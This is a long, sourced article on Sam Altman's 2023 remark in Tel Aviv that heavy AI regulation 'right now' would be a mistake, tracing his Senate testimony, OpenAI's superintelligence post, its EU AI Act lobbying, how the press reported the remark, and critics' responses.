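# Sam Altman's 2023 remark that it would be a mistake to regulate current AI models

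## What Altman asked governments to regulate in May 2023

On 5 June 2023, in a talk at Tel Aviv University, Sam Altman, chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, called it "a mistake to go put heavy regulation on the field right now". He said his calls for oversight concerned future systems more powerful than those then on the market.

Three weeks before the remark, Altman asked the United States Senate to license AI developers. The Associated Press (2023) led its report with his statement that government intervention would be "critical". The two positions may be consistent, depending on which models each covered.

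Altman co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4, a stronger model that paying subscribers could use through ChatGPT. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman called such models "large-scale statistical prediction machines", which write replies by predicting one word after another. When he spoke of today's models that spring, he meant GPT-4 and its rivals. In May he also began a world tour to talk with political leaders and the public. The tour covered 17 cities, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), and included London and Tel Aviv.

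### The Senate hearing of 16 May

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses on 16 May: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and long-standing critic of systems like ChatGPT. In Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Dick Durbin says he cannot recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman's opening statement was more guarded. He said the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks", and asked for government intervention to deal with "increasingly powerful models".

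Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would first create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. Under such a system, a developer needs official permission to build or release a model, much as an airline or a drug maker needs permission to operate. Altman would then write safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers ("self-replicate and self-exfiltrate"). Finally, he would require independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, to check whether a model met the standards.

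All of this depends on what counts as the "certain scale." When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what the law would cover, Altman described two ways to set the threshold.

He said the easier one is a compute threshold, which would bring a model under the licensing regime if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Developers can count computation and estimate it before training begins. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. As researchers find more efficient algorithms, the same amount produces a more capable model, so Altman said the threshold would have to change.

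He preferred a capability threshold, which he called "harder to do, but I think more accurate". The law would name the abilities that bring a model under the regime, and less capable models could go ahead "with a different framework". When Ossoff asked which abilities, Altman first offered to follow up later, then gave two examples: a model that can persuade people or manipulate their behaviour and beliefs, and a model that could help someone create novel biological agents.

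Altman's persuasion example makes it hard to place GPT-4 safely below his threshold. Earlier in the hearing, when Senator Josh Hawley asked about models that could steer voters, Altman called the general ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade one of his areas of greatest concern. A few minutes after naming the threshold, he told Ossoff that these systems could already influence people "in obvious and in very nuanced ways". A persuasion threshold could therefore have covered the models of 2023 or exempted them, depending on how much persuasion it allowed. Altman, who said he was answering off the cuff, gave no figure or test.

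He had been much clearer with Senator Mazie Hirono, who spoke before Ossoff. Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for such a technology, and brought up a fake image of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread online. Altman replied that it would be "a great policy" to require labels on generated images. Hirono pointed out that this did not require a whole licensing scheme. Altman agreed, saying licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" because rules such as labelling did not need a new agency. He wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, which he said might take a long time to reach.

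So the exemption Altman described for the models of 2023 was from licensing, and he mentioned it alongside a rule he wanted for those models.

Some of Altman's other answers that day were less precise. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence, and Altman agreed, saying "We've been calling for this." When Senator Peter Welch said that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and that AI systems should be no different, Altman called it "a great analogy". Nobody mentioned a threshold in either exchange, so a viewer who saw only those clips could reasonably have concluded that Altman wanted ChatGPT to require a licence.

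Of the three witnesses, only Altman made the heaviest duties depend on how capable a model is. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines in the United States. He said somebody has to look first if a company is going to "introduce something to 100 million people", which would cover a mass-market chatbot whether or not it came anywhere near AGI. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses, with the strictest for the riskiest, and opposed a new agency for the technology itself. She also warned against failing to hold companies accountable for harms "they're causing today".

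He did not say the next model would cross the threshold for regulation either. Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Marcus, that called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that it saw nothing that would make training the next model too dangerous. He preferred audits and safety standards to a pause of fixed length.

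### What he favoured for products already on the market

Altman accepted several rules for the AI of 2023, including image labels. He told Hawley that people should know when they are talking to an AI, and that companies should face rules on what they disclose about models that can persuade. With a presidential election due the following year, he thought "some regulation would be quite wise" in this area. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, proposed independent testing labs and something like nutrition labels for models, Altman called it a great idea and said independent audits were very important too.

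Ossoff asked whether the country needed a national privacy law. "I think it'd be good," Altman said. He said users should at least be able to delete their data and to keep companies from training on it. Hawley proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Altman thought they already could, and said "definitely yes" to clearer laws on the technology and on consumer protection. He wanted a new framework in which the companies that make AI tools share responsibility with the people who use them. He did not claim protection under Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

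With these concessions, Altman accepted some rules for existing products, so it is wrong to say he wanted none. But he offered little detail. In most cases a senator raised the idea and Altman agreed in a sentence or two, and on privacy he objected that the subject was far outside his expertise. He volunteered an agency, tests and a penalty only for the licensing regime.

Altman still made the same distinction in his written follow-up to the senators, which he signed on 22 June, two and a half weeks after Tel Aviv. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". (A foundation model is a large general model on which other products run.) For the present, he pointed to voluntary commitments by companies on matters such as testing before release, and to the many laws that already applied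 to OpenAI's products. He admitted that nobody had settled how to define the models that would need a licence.

OpenAI's internal procedure, as he described it there, used a similar threshold. A safety board gave extra review to models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Models comparable to those already released did not go to the board, though they might still face other tests. His proposal to the Senate would have added review by a public authority at roughly the same threshold.

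Altman gave two reasons for keeping the strictest rules narrow. When Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman answered that it might slow American industry enough for China or somebody else to get ahead. It might also impose requirements that only a large firm could meet on small companies and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use. "The regulatory pressure should be on us", he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus agreed and added the danger of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain.

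### "Governance of superintelligence"

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever put the argument in writing in a post for OpenAI. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) concerns "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

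For such systems, they wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. They also thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers released them.

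Altman had already cited the IAEA as a precedent at the hearing, where he admitted that the idea sounded naive. He thought it could work because training the largest models takes specialised chips that few companies can supply, and the United States has power over those companies. The post also suggests that tracking computing power and energy use would help an inspector find the projects that matter. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then write them into law. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

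In the next passage, headed "What's not in scope", Altman and his co-authors thought it important that companies and open-source projects could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They accepted that existing systems carried risks, but wrote that these "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies" and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. They thought that applying similar standards to technology far below the threshold would weaken the focus on the systems that worried them.

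Of everything Altman put his name to in May, this comes closest to what he would say in Tel Aviv. The post gives no evidence for its comparison with other internet technologies. That comparison would have reassured few of the senators who had just questioned him, since several had named social media as the technology Congress failed to regulate in time. Altman himself had told Senator Amy Klobuchar that generative AI "is not social media" and needed a different response.

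Altman's position on audits in the post is harder to reconcile with what he said at the hearing. He had praised independent audits in his exchange with Blumenthal while discussing the accuracy of models like ChatGPT, but the post lists audits among the burdens that models below the threshold should not face. He may have had two kinds of audit in mind, a published scorecard and a compulsory inspection, but he did not distinguish between them in either place.

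### The draft EU AI Act and the warning in London

The question was more pressing in Europe, where lawmakers were already writing rules that would reach GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act, proposed in 2021, sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few uses and put strict duties, such as transparency, traceability and human oversight, on those it classed as high-risk. That approach works well enough for a program that only screens job applicants, but it is harder to apply to general-purpose AI such as GPT-4, which the same customer can use to screen applicants or to write a joke. In the spring of 2023 lawmakers added duties for the developers of foundation models, who would have to identify and address the risks of their products. Quartz quoted the European Parliament on the further requirements for models like GPT: disclosing that AI had generated the content, designing the model so that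 it does not produce illegal content, and publishing summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

None of this waited for AGI.

After speaking at University College London on 24 May, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft EU AI Act, as Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. He objected mainly to the high-risk category, which as then worded might have included ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had argued before, including when lobbying in Brussels in 2022, that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," Altman said, adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He also said that the law was "not inherently flawed", and on stage that day he had asked for something between the traditional European and American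 approaches.

In full, it was a conditional statement about compliance. But Altman also told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating" and that he had heard it would be pulled back (DW, 2023). When a company says it may leave a market while lawmakers are still revising a law it hopes they will soften, it is also putting pressure on them.

European politicians took it that way. Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, wrote on Twitter the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Altman had spent that week meeting leading politicians in France, Spain, Poland, Germany and Britain (Reuters, 2023). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, accused him of pushing his agenda in individual countries and told reporters that this would not influence Brussels. He said that single provisions might change,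 but the general direction would not (The Decoder, 2023). Altman had also reportedly cancelled a planned visit to Brussels (The Decoder, 2023).

On Friday 26 May, two days after the London event, Altman withdrew the warning. In a tweet that Courthouse News quoted, he described a "very productive week of conversations in europe about how to best regulate AI!" and said that OpenAI was excited to keep operating there and "of course" had no plans to leave. He did not mention the high-risk category in the tweet.

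## What Altman said in Tel Aviv on 5 June 2023 and how it was reported

Ten days after that tweet, Altman appeared in the Smolarz Auditorium at Tel Aviv University with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the superintelligence post. Nadav Cohen, a computer scientist at the university, moderated. Scheer (2023) reported for Reuters that about 1,200 people attended. A writer who was there recalled in ISRAEL21c's *‘There’s never been a better time to be an entrepreneur’* that the organisers had overbooked the hall and cancelled many tickets, and that dozens of people still waited outside hoping for a seat.

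The university filmed the event, and Canadian Friends of Tel Aviv University's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was hosted by Tel Aviv University* (2023) linked to the video the same day. Nobody seems to have published a transcript, so the written evidence for his exact words is limited to what journalists quoted.

### The remark in context

Altman made the remark while he and Sutskever were discussing what could go wrong with AI. According to Hayadan's *Sam Altman CEO of OPEN AI*, an account on an Israeli science site, Cohen had said he could think of three threats: AI could make many jobs redundant, let a single hacker do what used to take many, or get out of control and perhaps cause human extinction.

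Sutskever addressed all three. On misuse, he said that they were "not talking about the AI of today" and that a much more advanced system could cure every disease or create a disease worse than any before it, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist*, Gan-El's article for the Israeli news site Ynet. Altman then turned to what the world should do about the dangers. Neither account mentions anyone asking Altman whether governments should regulate ChatGPT. His sentence on regulation seems to have been part of a longer answer about superintelligence.

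The fullest press version of that answer is in AFP's *AI boss says 'heavy regulation' now could block progress* (2023), which the South African channel eNCA also ran. Altman said his call for oversight was not aimed at "the systems of today". He called heavy regulation of the field "right now" a mistake, and said the same of trying "to slow down the incredible innovation". But he said the world might have to confront a superintelligence that is "not really well aligned", meaning one whose goals do not match what people want, within the next decade. He called a decade "not very long for the institutions of the world to adapt".

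Most of Altman's answer concerned systems that did not yet exist. He repeated OpenAI's proposal to address the danger from such systems with a global organisation that could license models, audit their safety and set tests they must pass. He compared this organisation with the IAEA, as he had in May.

### How the reports differed

AFP, Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) all printed the sentence on heavy regulation in the same words, except that AP, whose story Newsday (2023) carried, started its quotation after "I think". Without a transcript, their agreement is good evidence of what Altman said. Tel Aviv University's podcast page, *OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman*, has the same sentence but adds no further evidence, because the text around it repeats AP's story almost word for word.

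Gan-El's wording changes the meaning slightly. In the agencies' version, Altman opposes heavy regulation "or" an attempt to slow innovation down, which are two separate objections. In Gan-El's, he opposes only heavy regulation intended "to try and slow down the great innovation and benefits", so someone who wanted strict rules for another reason, such as privacy, could agree with him. The agencies' version is more likely to be right, and it also fits Altman's reply to Dror Globerman, a broadcaster in the audience, who asked why OpenAI was building something it considered dangerous. According to Israel National News, Altman answered that AI was "unstoppable" and said, "Stopping it won't work".

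ISRAEL21c has a shorter quotation, "mistake to go for heavy regulation now". Hayadan paraphrases Altman as thinking heavy regulation unnecessary for the moment, which is milder than calling it a mistake. The local accounts are not always reliable on details. Hayadan credits Altman with a line about the "big mistake" of building AI that nobody understands, while Gan-El attributes a very similar line to Sutskever. Still, everyone who reported the sentence kept the words "heavy" and "now".

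Only AFP made the remark the focus of its story. Its headline was about heavy regulation blocking progress, though its opening line also mentioned Altman's call for long-term oversight. Reuters opened with Israel's part in reducing the risks of AI and Altman's interest in investing there, and Al Arabiya ran the Reuters story under the headline *OpenAI CEO sees ‘huge’ Israeli role in reducing risks from the technology* (2023). Scheer mentioned the remark only after a passage on jobs. AP opened with Altman's pleasure that world leaders wanted to contain the risks, which is where The Hill got its headline, *OpenAI boss ‘heartened’ by talks with world leaders*. Ynet's headline was about Sutskever's warning against building AI that nobody can control.

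The Times of Israel left the sentence out. In its story, which appears in The Australian Jewish News as *Israel will have 'huge role' to play in AI revolution*, both men ask for a regulator like those that control nuclear power. Depending on which report they read, readers could learn that Altman opposed heavy regulation or that he wanted a nuclear-style watchdog, though neither journalist had misreported him.

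Scheer added that Altman "said he would obey regulations unlike some social media companies". Altman was answering Globerman, who had asked whether OpenAI would comply with rules that limited it or try to evade them, as he said Mark Zuckerberg had. In the answer that Israel National News printed, Altman said that people at Facebook had meant well but had the wrong incentives, whereas OpenAI's founders had looked for a structure that would "let us warmly embrace regulation". Analytics India Magazine's *When Sam Altman was Stumped* gives more of the answer, including how the founders weighed their need for money to buy computing power against their mission. Neither version contains an outright promise to comply, so although Scheer's summary is a reasonable interpretation, "obey" may well be the reporter's word.

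### The shorter version

In the version people often repeat, Altman said it would be a mistake to regulate current AI models. None of the news reports from Tel Aviv has this wording, which drops "heavy" and changes "the field" to "current models". Someone could arrive at it by merging two statements in AFP's story, where the sentence on heavy regulation comes straight after Altman's statement that oversight was not aimed at "the systems of today".

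The earliest written use of the short form with a firm date seems to be from 17 March 2024. Big Y (2024), in *Sam Altman's World Tour, in 16 Moments*, wrote that Altman had repeatedly opposed "any regulation of current models" during the tour and thought it "would be a mistake to go regulate the current models of today". This page, on VOC AI's company website, is a poor source. It renders ChatGPT as "Chachi PT" and misspells Sutskever's name two ways, which suggests that software transcribed it from a video. It also names no city. AI Explained (2023), a YouTube channel, had published a video with the same title on 13 June 2023. If the words come from that video, the short form was in use eight days after the talk.

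Altman may also have said the short form himself at another stop on the tour, during which he gave many talks. "To go regulate" sounds like speech and closely resembles the "to go put" he said in Tel Aviv. If he did say it elsewhere, the quotation is genuine and only its attribution to Tel Aviv is wrong. Choosing between these explanations would require matching the words to a recording.

The blog Jabberwocking similarly quoted the superintelligence post's exemption for models below the threshold and concluded that OpenAI wanted all its current work to be "entirely unregulated". But the post left existing systems to society's ordinary ways of handling such technology, which could include laws.

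### What "heavy" could mean

Taken literally, the short form means no rules at all for the models of 2023. The Tel Aviv sentence only weakly supports that reading, because a speaker who opposed every rule would have had little reason to say "heavy". The word could have been a courtesy, since none of the reports mentions Altman naming a lighter rule he would accept, but he had accepted several three weeks earlier, including image labels.

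There is better evidence for a narrower interpretation, that he opposed licences and audits for those models. The oversight he said was not meant for today's systems consisted of licences, audits and required tests, and the superintelligence post calls licences and audits "burdensome mechanisms". He did not define "heavy" any more precisely than that.

Altman left unclear which models the global body would cover. In AP's longer quotation, it would work "at the very highest end at the frontier of compute power and techniques". GPT-4 was at the frontier in June 2023, so it would have needed a licence that summer if the body's authority moved with the frontier, but not if that authority began at a fixed, higher level of capability. "The systems of today" suggests a fixed level, but Altman did not say what it was, just as he had not in the Senate.

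Altman's words are best read as a claim that it was too early for heavy rules. He said "right now", and he was talking about "the field", which is wider than a set of models. The remark is compatible with his opposing licences for the models of 2023, but it leaves open what else he counted as heavy and what would have to happen before he would consider such rules timely. He still held this view in November, when Fortune (2023) reported that he thought the technology of the day did not need heavy regulation.

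None of the reports quotes Altman on the draft EU AI Act during the talk. Scheer connected the act to Altman's remark by mentioning it in the very next sentence, so a reader could easily think Altman was criticizing it.

Altman's remarks elsewhere about European regulation were mixed. In London he had told Reuters that the draft would overregulate. The day after Tel Aviv, The National (2023), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, quoted him as saying "I think regulation in Europe is good." He denied having threatened to leave, and said that if OpenAI could not comply with the law, it would not break it. This barely softened his London position, because a company can avoid breaking a law by leaving. By early July he had met Thierry Breton, and the two had agreed they were aligned on regulation, according to The Japan Times (2023).

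General goodwill of this kind is weak evidence of what Altman thought about any particular clause. His main complaint had been about the high-risk category, and he had told senators that he favoured disclosure rules. The best guess is that he would have called the high-risk duties heavy, at least if they applied to GPT-4, but not the disclosure duties.

### Whether he had reversed himself

AFP reminded readers of Altman's appeal to the Senate just before quoting the remark, and the contrast suggests a change of mind. The Japan Times had earlier described a similar change in London, writing that he "told a different story" there than in Washington.

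The impression Altman made in May helps explain this. After the hearing, Senator Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" and praised his willingness to commit to specific action, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. A warning against heavy regulation would have surprised anyone who remembered that praise, or Altman's agreement with Senator Graham that "these tools" should need a licence.

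Altman's position on licensing had not changed. Three weeks earlier, on 16 May, he had told Senator Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". In Tel Aviv he again exempted "the systems of today" from much the same proposal.

Altman's answer to Hirono was about licences. It does not show what he thought in May of other demanding rules for GPT-4, such as compulsory testing before release, so it cannot prove that his view of heavy regulation in general stayed the same.

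Altman's emphasis changed with his audience. In front of senators, he agreed to one rule after another for existing products. In Tel Aviv, he told entrepreneurs that this was the best time to found a company he had ever seen. He warned against regulating too much too soon, and no reporter recorded him asking for any rule on the products OpenAI was already selling. Newman, Miller and Hughes (2023), in *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators*, wrote that same day that he hoped to persuade regulators to rein in AI, "but not too much". That description would also have fit his position in Washington.

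## Critics who said the position protected existing products, and Altman's replies

Most of the best-known criticisms of Altman's position appeared in May 2023, before his Tel Aviv remark, and responded to the Senate hearing or the superintelligence post. Two prominent ones came later, from TIME on 20 June and from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 14 September, but neither quotes the remark. The criticisms are still relevant to it because in Tel Aviv Altman repeated the position these critics disliked, that the systems of 2023 should be exempt from the strictest oversight.

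Some critics thought Altman was asking for too little regulation of the products OpenAI already sold. Others thought the licences he proposed would be too burdensome and would keep competitors out.

### Accountability for present harms

The complaint that critics quoted most came from Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI. In the week of the Senate hearing, she told The Verge that people in the AI industry "position accountability right out into the future", generally by talking about AGI. Bjarnason (2023), in *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, noted the article under its original headline on 21 May. On 24 May, The Verge's report on Altman's London talk, *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, applied her words to "people like Altman".

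West wanted lawmakers to discuss faulty predictive policing, racially biased facial recognition and misinformation. Only misinformation clearly involved OpenAI's products, so a licence for GPT-4 would have done little about the other two. She argued that talk of AGI drew attention away from these problems. She had some grounds for this, since The Verge noted that nobody at the hearing mentioned AI-driven surveillance. But the senators spent most of their time on other harms from existing systems, such as election misinformation, lost jobs and the use of copyrighted songs. Near the end of the hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, Altman called that emphasis "appropriate" and asked the senators to talk about more capable systems as well.

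The complaint is stronger when applied to his proposals, since the agency, the required tests and the power to withdraw a licence were all meant for later models. West also told the New York Times that it was ironic to hear concern about harm from people who were "rapidly releasing into commercial use" the systems responsible for it. The AI Now Institute's *The Senate is getting a crash course on how to regulate AI* reprints her remark.

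Lowering Altman's threshold to cover GPT-4 would probably not have satisfied her. She feared that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" and that companies would then carry on as before, with no real liability when their systems went wrong. She preferred the direction of the draft EU AI Act, which would ban some harmful uses outright.

IBM's Christina Montgomery also wanted companies to answer for AI they had already deployed. She said so at the hearing on 16 May when asked about the dangers of a new agency, so she was not rebutting Altman directly. Earlier she had told Senator Chris Coons that "we don't want to slow down regulation to address real risks right now", and that existing regulators had authority in their own fields. She later said, as an example, that a company that discriminates when it lends or hires is responsible today, whether a person or an AI tool made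 the decision. IBM had its own interest here. It sold to businesses and had no consumer platform, so rules on chatbots and election misinformation would have fallen mostly on other companies.

Altman was open to present accountability and had told Senator Hawley that clearer laws on AI and consumer protection would be a good thing. But when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit to not training models on artists' copyrighted work without their consent, he did not make the commitment. He said that creators deserved control over their work and should benefit from the technology. On WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the journalist Will Oremus pointed out that OpenAI had already trained on such work without consent, which Altman had not mentioned. A consent rule would have been expensive for products already on sale, unlike the labels and disclosures he readily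 accepted.

The best evidence that this emphasis influenced policy comes from Matt O'Shaughnessy's September 2023 commentary for Carnegie, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. The White House had recently negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI developers, which covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". O'Shaughnessy thought this limit matched what companies like OpenAI had lobbied for, and that it largely freed them from responsibility for the reliability and economic risks of systems they were bringing to market. He cited Altman's answer to Senator Hirono that licences were for later models, and wrote that Altman had dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. That criticism is fair on copyright but less so on privacy, since Altman had supported a national privacy law and a right to opt out of training.

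Altman gave one reply in an interview with The Guardian, excerpted in Comezinhas' *lido 0* (2023), a blog. The interview took place during his London visit in May and was published in June. He said that near-term and long-term problems were all important, and named sophisticated disinformation and perhaps cybersecurity as the next serious ones. But OpenAI's mission was AGI, so he thought it "very reasonable that we talk about that more". This explains why a company would give more speeches about AGI, but not why its proposals for law should have the same balance.

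He came closer to conceding the point on 16 November, at a summit of chief executives in San Francisco, the day before OpenAI's board removed him. According to Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, Altman summed up his message as "Trust us, this is going to get really powerful and really scary", with a request to regulate it later. He said it was hard to "land that message" without seeming to suggest that policymakers should ignore present harms. He treated this mostly as a communication problem. West's complaint was about who bears the consequences when a system causes harm in the meantime, which a clearer explanation would not settle.

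### OpenAI's products and the draft EU AI Act

A harsher accusation was that Altman wanted the exemption because it covered what OpenAI was selling. On Jabberwocking, about 23 May, the blogger Kevin Drum guessed that superintelligence was the better part of twenty years away and concluded that waiting for it "amounts to no effective regulation at all". The risk of waiting does depend on how long the wait is. Altman and his co-authors thought such systems conceivable within ten years, and AI might reach the thresholds he had suggested to the Senate, such as helping to make biological agents, well before that. Drum also doubted that anyone could regulate AI effectively. He thought Altman was disingenuous, but did not necessarily think he was wrong.

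Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, made the accusation at more length in late May in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. She was responding to the superintelligence post, which proposed exempting weaker models from licences and audits. In her view, a company that refuses audits is asking that nobody check whether it follows good practice, and one that refuses licences is asking that nobody check whether its staff are qualified.

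Bryson's reading of "licenses" as professional qualifications is doubtful, because the post was about permission to develop a model. A later footnote of hers also went too far in describing the aim as freedom from all product regulation, since the post exempted weaker models only from the kind of regulation it had just described. Her point about audits is much harder to answer. Without inspections, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer tests its products properly, and under the post's scheme nobody could have forced OpenAI to let them inspect GPT-4.

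Documents published two weeks after Altman's Tel Aviv appearance gave this accusation some support. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Billy Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME on records obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. According to the official record, they were concerned that the law would class general-purpose AI systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials left thinking OpenAI, like other large technology companies, feared "overregulation", and that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

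OpenAI replied that September in a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", the company argued, though customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It therefore wanted the law to focus on those uses. It agreed that AI used to make hiring decisions should count as high-risk, but did not want the same label on a tool that drafts job advertisements for a person to review.

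Some of the white paper's arguments were good. One draft would have exempted developers of general-purpose models from the high-risk duties if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It suggested exempting developers who ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. It also wanted developers to be able to make safety fixes without waiting for a new official assessment each time.

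In the white paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment under discussion in the European Parliament that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for authentic human writing, a description that fit GPT-3 fairly well. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to rely on the act's transparency rules, which it was willing to see amended, and gave watermarks as one possible safeguard. Altman took a similar position before the Senate eight months later, when he accepted labels for existing products and reserved licences for later ones.

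The text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, after reading the white paper for TIME. She thought OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it confusing that a company could boast of its safety measures but refuse to have them made the legal minimum.

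Leufer's summary is a little unfair, since OpenAI's proposed wording would have made checks for misuse a legal condition of the exemption. But OpenAI would have carried out the checks itself, and the wording did not provide for outside review.

An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had written at the request of EU policymakers, that the draft had "evolved substantially" since then, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The statement did not address the accusation that OpenAI asked for regulation in public while seeking weaker rules in private.

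Chander's comment that "they got what they asked for" does not show how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered. Microsoft, Google and the United States government had also lobbied to keep the heaviest duties off the makers of general-purpose models. In a position paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the US government called risk-management duties for all such providers "very burdensome" and in some cases impossible to meet. OpenAI also did not escape regulation, since the text that TIME calls final kept the new duties on foundation models. That text was Parliament's version, which still had to be negotiated with the EU's member governments. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported making foundation models a separate category.

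The documents show that OpenAI had a commercial interest in keeping its models out of the high-risk category and acted on it, but not what Altman meant by "heavy regulation" in Tel Aviv. The white paper was written nine months before the remark, before ChatGPT existed, and deals with GPT-3. Altman could also have sincerely believed in an exemption that benefited his company. Still, the white paper gives a good reason not to take his judgement of GPT-4's risks on trust, and he offered little public evidence for it. Critics were still making this accusation in 2026, when *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported a charge of "regulatory nihilism".

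### Whether licences would protect the leaders

Other critics objected to the licences themselves. Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, told The Verge after the Senate hearing that "regulation invariably favours incumbents". Clem Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, compared a licence to train models to "requiring a license to write code" and thought it would concentrate power further. Both had businesses to protect, but their argument is plausible, because tests, audits and lawyers cost a small developer about as much as a large one, and Microsoft was funding OpenAI. At the hearing, Senator Hawley had said that regulatory agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate".

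This charge of regulatory capture conflicts with the previous one. Critics who thought Altman was shielding GPT-4 wanted more rules for it, while Mostaque and Delangue feared that rules would crush smaller developers. Requiring licences for 2023 models would have ended OpenAI's exemption but made the problem worse for its competitors. Altman noted the tension in the Guardian interview, where he called it "funny" that the same people accused OpenAI of both neglecting short-term problems and seeking regulatory capture.

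The two accusations can both be true, though, and Bryson made both. Altman never said where the licensing threshold would be. If it were just above GPT-4, OpenAI could go on selling GPT-4 without a licence, while a smaller rival would need one as soon as it tried to build something better. OpenAI would need one for its next model too, but as the leader it could comply more easily. If the threshold were far above GPT-4, rivals could catch up with OpenAI and even overtake it before they needed a licence, so the scheme would give OpenAI little protection for years.

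In New Delhi on 7 June, two days after speaking in Tel Aviv, Altman was asked whether OpenAI wanted strict rules in order to hold back future competitors (Debarghya Sanyal and Sourabh Lele, *India could lead global conversations around AI regulation*). He replied that there should be "no regulation on smaller companies" and that OpenAI had asked for regulation only "on ourselves and people bigger", according to Reuters' *OpenAI against regulation of smaller AI startups*. At the same event he again supported audits, licences and safety tests before release.

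Altman's answer addresses the fear that licensing would burden today's start-ups. It does not help much with a start-up that later builds a frontier model, because the exemption for small companies would spare it while the threshold for capable models would cover it. His answer was also more sweeping than his Senate testimony, in which he said of smaller companies and open-source projects that "we still need them to comply with things", because a smaller model could also cause great harm.

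Altman's New Delhi answer also did not help him against the accusation that he was protecting existing products. He had said in Tel Aviv that this oversight was not aimed at current systems, so it would not have covered GPT-4, even though regulation "on ourselves" sounds like a burden OpenAI was accepting at once. He also told the New Delhi audience that he lost the most sleep over the hypothetical idea that OpenAI had "already" done something really bad by launching ChatGPT, through some complicated feature of the system it had not understood. That possibility is a reason for outsiders to examine existing models, even if it is unlikely.

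Altman also told senators that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models anyway, "just because of the resources required". He saw dangers in this but also a benefit, since a regulator would have fewer developers to watch closely. If he was right about the costs, a licence would add little to the existing barrier to entry. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also thought licensing above some threshold could work, perhaps with licences for individual developers instead of companies, but warned that it would depend on standards that firms could not easily bend to their advantage.

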